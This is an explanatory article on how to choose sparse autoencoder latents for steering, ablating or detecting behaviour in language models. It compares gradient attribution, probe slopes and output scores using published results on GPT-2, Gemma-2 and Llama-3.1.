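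In the last row, the probe is exactly right, and the gradient's estimate is twice the actual effect. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and setting an activation of 2 to zero is not a small change here. The formula explains why the probe and the gradient disagree, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradient is more accurate.

### Testing the predictions on four models

Guo and colleagues tested which prediction is more accurate in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their 11 tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They chose the latents on 7,063 prompts and tested interventions on 1,755 others. They measured the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations within each task.

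The comparisons included only prompts with the same task, answer and length. Otherwise the probes would mostly have learned differences between answers, for example between prompts about Turkey and prompts about Italy. These probes predict the model's log-probability for an answer rather than a label such as "is in French".

For each task, the researchers took the ten latents with the steepest probe slopes and steered the model slightly along each one. The probe slopes were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the actual effects. The gradient was closer to the actual effect than the probe slope was in all 380 combinations of latent and task. A gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step, so the size of the probes' errors is more informative than the gradient's accuracy.

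Ablation is a harder test for the gradient because it removes a latent entirely. For this test, they used latents chosen by FDFI.

| Model | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 97% | 35% |

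Guessing would get about half of the signs right, and the probes score lower because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts zero effect whenever the latent is inactive there, but the ablation removes the latent from every token except the first. The average errors are therefore a fairer comparison than the signs.

The researchers also tried probes on activations averaged over the prompt. These probes rarely predicted zero, but they still overstated the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

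To test whether gradients help to *choose* latents, they used several methods to pick sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the log-probability of the right answer more than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than those chosen by mean difference in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, but the overall advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the gradient did no better on average than the mean difference.

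A larger change in either direction counts as a better result in this test, and the gradient method selects for large changes. The test doesn't show whether the ablation also damages the model's other abilities, and it covers only one layer of each model.

Gradients become less useful for identifying the most effective latent as steering gets stronger. In another test, the researchers checked whether the gradient ranked that latent first in 28 combinations of model and task. It did in all 28 when they steered by one standard deviation, but in only 16 when they steered by the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that activation, it did in five, compared with about three for random guessing.

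### Choosing latents for steering

A latent that activates on French text does not necessarily make the model write French. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. The paper scores latents as input features and as output features, and finds that few score highly on both.

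Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, describe how to calculate the output score:

1. Find the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, by passing the direction straight to the model's output layer.
2. Calculate P = (1 − best rank of these tokens / vocabulary size) × highest probability of any of them.
3. Amplify the latent, calculate P again, and subtract the original value.

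Suppose the promoted tokens are common French words and the model is writing in English. If amplifying the latent moves one of these words to the top of the ranking and raises its probability from almost zero to 0.4, the output score is about 0.4. If the latent only detects French, amplifying it may leave the score near zero. Calculating the score requires no class labels.

Arad and colleagues found that removing latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective and competitive with supervised methods. Wang and colleagues tested the same score on 90 SAEs for three models and got a smaller but consistent improvement of 71 to 80 per cent.

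They also propose choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This gave still better results, but they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Unless they measured the final score on new prompts, some of the improvement may be luck.

An SAE's interpretability, meaning how easy its latents are to describe, was a poor guide to how well it steers. Of two SAEs picked at random from the 90, the more interpretable one steered better about 65 per cent of the time. This fell to about 54 per cent, close to chance, when Wang and colleagues kept only the latents chosen by confidence.

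*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. However, latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well. Adding such latents may help when a concept has split into several latents.

### When labels helped

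Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and that instructing the model in the prompt worked best. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero.

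*Steering LLMs?* argues that the SAEs did badly partly because their latents had unreliable descriptions. The researchers matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had already given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent counted as detecting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. The researchers ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

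They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with these latents. On several forums, steering scored close to the published result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting still worked better than steering.

The researchers had tuned the method on layer 32, using seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) for tuning. The labels also could not inflate the result as they inflate a probe's test score, because the researchers used them to choose latents from forum posts but scored the latents on new texts that the model wrote in response to unrelated instructions.

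The comparison with LoRA is less certain, because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The researchers also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. Because they kept only the best matches, the result doesn't show that an SAE has a good latent for every concept a user might want.

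Dropping the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly, so latents chosen only for matching the tags often steered well. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' proof, which shows only that a correlation cannot guarantee an effect.

### Choosing for detection, explanation or intervention

If the purpose is detection, latents should be chosen using labels, for example by the difference in their mean activation between classes within the training folds. It doesn't matter whether the model uses these latents, because a detector for harmful requests is useful even if the model doesn't use the information.

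An explanation needs both correlational and causal evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model uses certain latents to continue a text in French. They could start with the latents whose mean activation differs most between French and other texts, then add those with the largest gradients for the log-probability of French words. The gradients may identify latents that are only weakly correlated with the label. The researcher should then remove the candidates on French texts, both separately and together, because other latents may compensate when only one is missing. Adding the candidates on English texts tests whether they can also make the model produce French.

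Gradients or output scores can quickly narrow thousands of latents down to a few dozen candidates for an intervention. The researcher should then try each candidate at the strength intended for use, since the best latent for a small push may not be the best for a large one. Choosing the most effective latent is also a form of selection, so its final score has to come from new prompts. That test should measure fluency and unrelated abilities as well as the intended effect. It should also compare the latent with a plain instruction in the prompt and with random active latents that change the activations by the same amount.
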